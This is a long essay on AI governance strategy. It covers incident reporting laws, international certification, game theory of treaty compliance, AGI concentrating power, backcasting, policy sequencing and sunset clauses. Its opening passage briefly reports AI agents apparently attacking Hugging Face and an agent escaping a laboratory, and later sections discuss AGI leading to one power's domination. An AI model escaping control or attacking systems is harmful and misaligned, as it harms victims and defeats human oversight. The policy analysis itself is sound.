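A government can share information only about incidents it knows of. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

The United States has no federal law of this kind, though the FRONTIER Act would create one. California's SB 53 requires companies to report to state officials, who may forward the reports to Washington. The usual deadline shrinks to 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Warnings can come late even with a short deadline, since OpenAI needed about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. China's general cybersecurity rules require some incidents to be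 reported within an hour, but they were not designed for an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory.

An agreement to limit training or share test results would also need inspectors whose findings other countries trust. Aviation regulators have long relied on each other's safety checks, and that trust suffered after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, the day after the second crash and two days before the United States did. Investigations then drew attention to how much certification work the US regulator had left to Boeing's employees. European regulators insisted on their own review before they let the aircraft fly again.

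The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would give foreign governments something similar to assess. But because developers would choose and pay the verifiers, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt a reassuring report. Stricter rules on verifiers' independence would therefore help abroad as well as at home. A treaty would also make such a law more valuable, because foreign developers would have to accept comparable checks.

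### Certifying governments

In *International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose linking national and international rules through an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. It would set minimum standards and check whether a country's laws and regulators met them. The country would still license and inspect its own developers, so foreign inspectors would see fewer company secrets.

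Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other specialised inputs to those countries. An uncertified country would then have to weigh the burden of regulating its developers against the loss of customers and chips. That loss would grow with each country that joined, giving those still outside more reason to join.

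The closest existing model is in aviation, where the US regulator checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. In 2021 it found that Mexico's did not and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its law and regained its rating in 2023. The Financial Action Task Force, whose members assess each other's rules on money laundering, also puts pressure on governments. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP in countries on the task force's "grey list".

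These examples also show where the proposal is weak. The United States could put pressure on Mexico because Mexican airlines needed American passengers. Few countries could afford to stop buying from the United States or China, so the two most important AI powers would be the hardest to discipline. Each might also lead its own group of certified countries. Customs officers cannot tell from a shipment of furniture which AI system helped design it. And the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its most dangerous project into a military laboratory.

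Small states would have to follow rules they had little part in writing. A country with no frontier developer might still need to pay for a regulator to keep exporting. Intelsat's interim agreements similarly limited latecomers' influence, capping the combined votes of all new members at 17%. They gained more say in 1973, but a similar nine-year wait could be far too long if AI advances quickly.

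### Whether rivals would keep their word

The most serious objection is that one side might secretly break the agreement. MacAskill is moderately optimistic about this. He thinks few leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months, because it could remove them from power, and that spies would probably notice if a rival sped up. Each government would then keep its promise because the other could respond.

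Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In an illustrative version, each country gets 3 a month if both go slowly and 1 if both race. A country that races while the other goes slowly gets 5. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a government values next month's result compared with this month's. If the other side takes n months to notice cheating and then races for good, cheating does not pay as long as

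δⁿ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

δ has to be at least 0.5 if detection takes one month and at least 0.94 if it takes a year. The higher value is still realistic for a government that cares about the next decade, so slow detection alone need not make the agreement fail.

The calculation changes if a secret lead can end the competition. Suppose the cheater has probability q of gaining permanent dominance, worth 5 a month indefinitely, before the other side notices. Otherwise both countries race and get 1 a month each. The cheater's expected long-run average is 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q a month, which exceeds the 3 from complying if q is above one half. Caring about the future then no longer helps sustain the agreement, because a patient government has the most to gain from permanent dominance.

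Software makes this danger greater. Inspectors may be able to count chips, but a better training method needs no new chips and can be known to only a few researchers. MacAskill himself doubts that anyone could write enforceable rules against rapid progress in software alone. An agreement would therefore be safer if it began before AI systems could do most AI research, while a secret lead was still unlikely to be decisive.

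### One power, several, or a shared project

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider what would happen after a company, country or coalition built AGI. The change might not be very dramatic, because progress could hit bottlenecks and competitors could soon catch up. But MacAskill thinks if progress were fast enough, whoever controlled the most advanced systems could gradually become something like a world government. The leaders of the AGI project would decide whom the systems obeyed, and those systems might soon do nearly all of the world's work.

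If one country led AI development, it could slow down at a dangerous moment without losing its lead. It could also use that lead to rule everyone else, and even a democracy might become autocratic once its leaders no longer needed human workers or soldiers. Several competing powers would limit each other, but each would be under pressure to take risks to keep up.

MacAskill's preferred compromise is a shared project modelled on Intelsat. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. He also wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. He thinks a coalition of democracies is more feasible at first than a project that includes China, although excluding China could intensify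 the race.

MacAskill tries to persuade the United States to share by arguing that 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it. The two are equal on average, so the argument works only for leaders who care more about avoiding the 20% chance of getting nothing than about controlling everything. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also objected that a multinational project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading. This risk is greater for AI than it was for satellites, because a thief can copy a model's weights.

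Intelsat's timetable would be dangerous for such a project. If the United States had most of the votes for the first nine years and AGI arrived in the fifth, the most important decisions would come before the renegotiation. Washington also kept its promise to renegotiate Intelsat when it still needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies, whereas a country with a decisive lead in AI might not need anyone's cooperation.

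America's partners have some leverage now because American AI developers still depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for their chips. The partners could offer continued supplies in return for a real share of control from the first day, such as a rule that no large training run can start without several governments' approval. If they instead accepted a promise of more votes later, they might have nothing left to bargain with when those votes were due.

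## Choosing a policy by its long-run effects

A country that bargains now for a share of control over AGI, instead of accepting a promise of votes later, is choosing a policy for effects that may be decades away. Most people who make decisions about AI can't predict effects that far ahead. A state legislator voting on an audit requirement can estimate what audits will cost next year, but she can't calculate how her vote will affect the distribution of power in 2080.

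A strategy makes this choice more manageable by adding an intermediate goal, a condition that a policy could bring about within a few years and that there is reason to expect would improve the long run. For example, an audit law might produce a few hundred people who can competently examine an AI model, and governments would need such people to verify almost any later agreement. A legislator can check in five years whether those people exist, but not whether their existence will improve the long run, so much depends on how she chose the intermediate goal.

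### Reasoning backward

One way to choose a policy is to start from the outcome. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defines policy as translating long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. Energy researchers call this method backcasting, a term John Robinson introduced in 1982. The planner describes a good outcome and asks what would have to be in place just before it. She repeats the question until she reaches something somebody can do now.

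Suppose the aim is for the United States and China to be able to limit AI training by agreement in 2035. Inspectors would need a chip register that had been running for about four years, so that few unregistered older chips still mattered. Legislators would have to pass the law by about 2030, and engineers would have to agree before then on how a chip proves its identity. Backward planning helps people find deadlines like these, which are easy to overlook when they consider one bill at a time.

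Germany has used the method in climate policy. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) recount in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* how the German environment ministry commissioned scenarios to show that renewables could supply a large share of the country's energy by mid-century. They think these studies influenced the government's 2011 decision to aim for at least 80% renewable electricity by 2050. A later plan worked back from the country's 2050 climate goals to a 2030 target for each sector of the economy.

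The outcome can also be much further in the future. Forethought points out that the Outer Space Treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies contain vastly more resources than the Moon. Forethought works back from the question of who will own other star systems, and suggests that any new space law could make claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few people would bother to oppose such a clause today.

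The method's weakness is that it relies on a long chain of steps, each of which can fail. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working once the previous one has, the whole plan has a 33% chance of working. A planner who has found one path to the outcome may also stop looking for others. Progress is also hard to track, because nobody has a measure of how close a society is to a good future with AI that is comparable to the tonnes of carbon dioxide Germany could use.

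### Policy sequencing

Legislators may be unable to pass the law they want. Many economists think the cheapest way to cut emissions is a carbon price, a charge on each tonne that companies emit, but few governments have managed to pass a high one. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, argue that California and the European Union made progress by supporting clean technology first, which lowered its cost and created industries that wanted stricter climate policy.

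Pahle and colleagues describe four barriers to a strict policy. It may cost too much, the groups that would lose from it may be too powerful, the government may lack the institutions to run it, and other countries may benefit without contributing. If b₁ to b₄ are the strictest policies that each barrier allows, the government can pass at most

min(b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄)

Suppose the limits are 3 for cost, 5 for opposition, 6 for institutions and 8 for other countries' behaviour. The strictest policy the government can pass is then 3. If subsidies make the technology so cheap that the cost limit rises to 9, the government can pass a policy of strictness 5, because opposition is now the lowest limit. More subsidies would not allow a stricter policy unless they also won over opponents. The next measure should reduce opposition, preferably without lowering another limit.

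German solar power shows how a policy can build support for itself and also provoke opposition. In 2000, solar power needed about €500 of support per megawatt-hour. Guaranteed prices gave manufacturers a protected market in which to learn, and costs fell steeply. The guarantees also created investors and equipment makers who defended the policy. But electricity customers paid for the guarantees through a surcharge, which rose from about €36 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €53 in 2013 and caused a public outcry. The government responded by introducing auctions. It also kept industry's support through exemptions, and by 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, paid a reduced surcharge or none.

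Meckling and colleagues accept that, under their preferred order, companies can collect more in subsidies than they need and a country can get stuck with an inefficient policy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* describes what the political scientist Nina Kelsey calls a "green spiral", in which a growing clean industry wins support for stricter policy, and the stricter policy makes the industry grow further. It adds that subsidies become more expensive as the groups receiving them grow.

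Researchers also disagree about how much the early measures achieve. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, argues that decarbonisation works best when subsidies come before carbon taxes, because people resist a tax on something they cannot yet replace. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, simulated the American economy and found that, to reach the same long-term emissions, a government that starts with subsidies later needs penalties about as large as if it had started with penalties. Both findings can be right, because subsidies may make a penalty easier to pass without making it smaller, and an energy model can't show how legislators would vote.

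For AI, a plausible sequence runs from disclosure to audits to binding safety standards. Officials learn from disclosure what companies already do, and audits train people who can judge whether a standard is realistic. Whether the early steps build support for later ones depends on who gains from them. A solar company that receives a subsidy also profits from a later carbon price, but a developer that receives a tax break for a data centre gains nothing from a later safety rule and may use the money to oppose it. Public funding for testing laboratories or security researchers would be closer to the solar subsidy, because stricter rules would give them more work.

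State laws can also be an early step toward stricter federal ones. Under the US Clean Air Act, California may ask for permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the federal ones, and other states may then adopt California's. Pahle and colleagues report that federal standards have repeatedly become stricter through this process. A federal AI safety law would block the same process if it barred states from setting stricter rules, but not if it only set a minimum standard.

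Slow sequencing is a bigger problem for AI policy than for climate policy. Germany passed its first law requiring utilities to buy renewable power in the early 1990s, some 20 years before it adopted the 80% target. A sequence that takes 20 years is of little use if the most important decisions about AI come in the next ten. It is also easy to mistake separate policies for a sequence. Pahle and colleagues say a convincing case must identify the barrier, show how the earlier policy lowered it and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. California's SB 53 seems to have led to Illinois's audit law, for example, but Illinois might have passed an audit law anyway.

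### Agreement without a shared theory

People who disagree about the long run can sometimes support the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) addressed a split between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who worry about much more capable future systems. They proposed that the two groups use what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on why it is right. For example, the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came from different religious and political traditions and settled on a text despite disagreeing about where rights come from.

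Stix and Maas think such an agreement makes sense when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. One example is a law against opaque systems that steer what people see and believe. People concerned with present harms might support it to protect consumers and voters, while those concerned with the distant future might support it because a government could use the same tools to make a society's values permanent. They find similar common ground on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse.

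Stix and Maas's historical evidence is suggestive but thin. In 2003 the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley had a bitter public dispute, and Stix and Maas believe that the nanotechnology field lost a chance to influence policy as a result. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But the treaty also saved both superpowers a great deal of money, so it is hard to know how much the scientists' unity mattered.

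Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements have limits. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because the parties never worked out where their reasons diverge. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which leaves the difficult choices for later. Incident reporting has this last problem, because nearly everyone in the debate supports it but a law has to define an incident. The FRONTIER Act's definition would cover a model that escapes its developer's control but miss most small frauds, so people worried about everyday harm would get much less from it.

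Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look for agreement on the direction of change instead of on a particular law. They ask how the arrival of AI far more capable than humans should alter people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. If someone gives a goal an emphasis of X today, she should give it f(X) in the new circumstances. If f adds 2, for example, people who start at 1, 4 and 9 move to 3, 6 and 11. They still disagree about how much the goal matters, but they all agree that it now matters more. Bostrom and colleagues call this a vector field approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

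Their clearest example is about generosity. Giving everyone in the world $40,000 a year would take 5% of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, or about six doublings. In a world that rich, even someone who cares only slightly about poverty could support the payment. The priority would then be to ensure that whoever controls the wealth is at least a little generous, since the difference between giving 0.1% and giving nothing would be enormous.

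The approach works only if f has a simple pattern. If new circumstances affected every ideology differently, f would just be a list of separate answers. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, if advanced AI gave each of two rivals more reason to attack the other, both would shift in the same direction, but neither would want both to attack more.

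Agreement on direction is also not enough to pass a bill. If current law stands at 2 on the scale and a bill would move it to 7, the person at 3 will prefer current law, even though she wants the law to be a little stricter. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later research. Some of their general aims are also in tension, since they want governments to be able to act fast and decisively without disrupting the existing distribution of power.

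### Keeping options open

Someone who doesn't trust any of these forecasts can try to leave the decision to people who will know more. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to change course after learning something. Forethought applies the idea to AI by recommending that governments delay decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how to divide resources in space. One of its suggestions is a rule that takes effect only if a certain event happens, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

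A sunset clause is a simpler way to preserve an option. Suppose, for illustration, that a new rule has a 60% chance of being good, worth +10 a year, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −10 a year. Everyone finds out which after three years, and the calculation covers 20 years. If the rule is permanent and proves bad, legislators have a 20% chance of repealing it. If it has a three-year sunset, they have a 70% chance of renewing it if it is good and a 10% chance if it is bad.

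| | Permanent rule | Three-year sunset |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 years | 3 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 6 | 6 |
| Next 17 years, if good | 0.6 × 170 = 102 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 170 = 71.4 |
| Next 17 years, if bad | −0.4 × 0.8 × 170 = −54.4 | −0.4 × 0.1 × 170 = −6.8 |
| Expected total | 53.6 | 70.6 |

Compared with the permanent rule, the sunset loses 30.6 because legislators sometimes let a good rule lapse, and gains 47.6 because they rarely renew a bad one. A rule that nobody could change would be worth 20 × 2 = 40. If legislators always kept good rules and ended bad ones after three years, the total would be 6 + 102 = 108, so the option to revise is worth up to 68. The permanent rule provides 13.6 of that, and the sunset 30.6.

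The result depends heavily on how legislators behave. If g is the probability that they renew a good rule, the sunset is better when

6 + 102g − 6.8 > 53.6

which means g must exceed about 53%. In a legislature that often fails to pass anything, g could easily be lower. The three-year limit in the June 2026 draft of the federal frontier AI bill would have faced this risk.

The choice also depends on how likely the rule is to prove good. If that chance is 80% instead of 60%, the permanent version is worth 126.8 and the sunset version 109.8. With the other numbers unchanged, the two are equal at 70%. A sunset is therefore better suited to a rule that people have real doubts about, such as a ban on AI personhood, than to one with a long record elsewhere, such as protection for whistleblowers.

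The least realistic assumption is probably that everyone knows the answer after three years. If nobody had learned anything by then, legislators would be as likely to renew a bad rule as a good one. The sunset would then be worth at most 40, and only if they always renewed the rule. A sunset clause is of little use unless the law also requires someone to collect evidence. Kolt and colleagues compared four AI frameworks, including American technical guidance described as a "living document" and Chinese rules labelled "interim". All four could change, but none specified what information should lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate everything tend to fail. But a law can leave the future decision open and still specify what officials must measure before they make it.

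A government that keeps its options open by postponing a decision may leave that decision to whoever is strongest later, a weakness the calculation leaves out. If countries put off deciding who may own resources in space, for instance, the first company to arrive could take them. A delay therefore needs a rule against such seizures in the meantime. Forethought favours such restrictions, though it warns that its proposals are not deeply vetted and that some may do harm.

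### When even the sign is unknown

All these methods assume that people have some idea whether a policy will make the distant future better or worse. The philosopher Hilary Greaves questioned this in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. The wash-out objection is that long-run effects fade. Greaves's problem arises if they last but nobody can tell whether they are good or bad.

Greaves distinguishes a harmless version of the problem, simple cluelessness, from a serious one, complex cluelessness. Helping someone across a road slightly changes the timing of their day, and perhaps of other people's, which can change which children are born and so affect the world for centuries. But there is no reason to think those effects would be better or worse than the effects of not helping, so it seems fine to ignore them. In complex cluelessness, there are serious arguments on both sides and no good way to weigh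 them. For example, an audit requirement might produce the trained inspectors that a future treaty will need, but it might also slow down the most careful developers and let a reckless one take the lead.

A calculation shows why this is so troubling. Suppose the requirement has a near-term benefit of 40 and a long-run effect of either +1,000 or −1,000, and let p be the probability that the long-run effect is good. The expected total is

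40 + 1,000 × (2p − 1)

which is zero when p is 48%. Someone who puts p at 49% should support the requirement, and someone who puts it at 47% should oppose it. No available evidence could tell them which is right. If they ignore the long run and count only the 40, they are in effect assuming that p is exactly 50%, which they have no better reason to believe.

One reply is to prefer intermediate goals that help in many different futures. Competent inspectors would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow and whether one country leads or several do. That makes training them more likely to be good, but not certain to be, because inspectors could also help an autocratic government control its rivals. Another reply is to gain time for people to learn more, though it is uncertain whether delay is good.

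The objection seems strongest when the choice is between similar, ordinary bills. A legislator choosing between a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports should probably decide on near-term grounds. The objection is weaker against efforts to prevent a small group from gaining permanent power over everyone else. Such a group might govern well, but if it governed badly, nobody could correct the mistake. That gives people some reason to expect that preventing this outcome would be good in the long run, even if they can't estimate how good.

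### Plans that fail and people they overlook

Grand plans have a poor record even over short periods. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how Tanzania's government moved millions of rural people into planned villages in the 1970s. Officials expected the villages to make farming more productive and services easier to provide, but farmers lost the use of land they knew well, and food production suffered. Scott thinks such schemes do the most damage when an authoritarian state backs confident planners and the public is too weak to resist.

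Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a related criticism of AI regulation. Regulators tend to assume that a rule will have roughly its intended effect, but companies adapt to it. They may redesign a product to fit a less regulated category, or pass the risk to their customers. Compliance can then rise while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz recommends treating each policy as a hypothesis, testing it in simulations where possible and revising it as results come in. The paper is a short argument with no new data, and its claim that risk-based rules fail for structural reasons seems too strong, since such rules have worked reasonably well for medicines and aircraft. But the advice is sound, and it answers much of Scott's criticism, because a government that expects to revise its plan has a reason to listen to the people affected.

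Long-run aims can also become an excuse for ignoring people who are suffering now. In expectation, a one-in-a-million chance of helping a trillion future people is worth as much as helping a million people for certain, and almost any present injury looks small by comparison. An official who reasoned this way could dismiss discrimination by hiring software as a distraction, or defend intrusive surveillance as necessary for a safe future.

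Stix and Maas reply that present problems affect how well a society can handle later ones. A country where AI has already damaged public debate will find it harder to respond to a more dangerous system. That is true, but it justifies helping only people whose problems affect the future. Someone wrongly refused a job because of a faulty system deserves a remedy even if her case has no effect on the distant future. A safer approach is to treat serious present harms as limits on what a strategy may do, rather than weighing them against distant benefits.

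A further objection is that people disagree about what a good future would be, and only a few of them are writing the strategies. Bostrom and colleagues try to be fair to everyone, including a hypothetical girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the risk if someone built a dangerous system, she should also share in the benefits if things go well. But a share of the benefits would not give her a say in the decisions. They also think it may be desirable for governments to be able to impose global arrangements much faster than treaties usually allow, while the girl's family might prefer a slower process in which their own government has a vote.

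The usual answer is to aim for a fair process and let future people decide what their world should be like. This helps, because people who disagree about religion or equality can still agree on elections and the right to object. But somebody has to choose the process, so some of the dispute remains. Intelsat's founders weighted votes by use of the network, which favoured rich countries, while one vote per country would have favoured small ones. Neither rule gives a vote to future generations, or to AI systems if any turn out to have interests that matter.

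### One strategy or many experiments

Uncertainty about the right policy is a reason to try several. If five states each try a different method of auditing AI developers and each method has an independent 30% chance of working well, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, compared with 30% for a single national method. The advantage is real only if officials can tell which method worked and the other states are willing to copy it.

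Experiments are much less attractive when one failure can hurt everyone, including countries that made better choices. If five countries each run their own AGI project and each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single such project would carry a 10% risk, but it would also give its owners a dangerous amount of power.

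A single strategy is therefore better when harm crosses borders, when competition pushes everyone to take more risk, or when a system works only if nearly everyone joins. A chip register needs nearly everyone to join, since a country that stays out can hide a training run. Independent experiments are better when failures stay local, results come quickly and people disagree about the aim. Rules on data centre water use fit these conditions well. A county that gets them wrong can look at its neighbours' rules and change its own, and the mistake does little harm to the rest of the country.

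Audits of frontier developers fall somewhere in between. A dangerous model can harm people everywhere, so there is a good case for requiring every developer to have some kind of audit. But nobody yet knows which methods work, and choosing a national method too early could keep better ones from developing. Governments could agree on a minimum duty and a common format for reporting results, then let states and auditors try different methods above that minimum. Without a common format, officials in one state could not tell whether another state's auditors had found more problems or just counted them differently.
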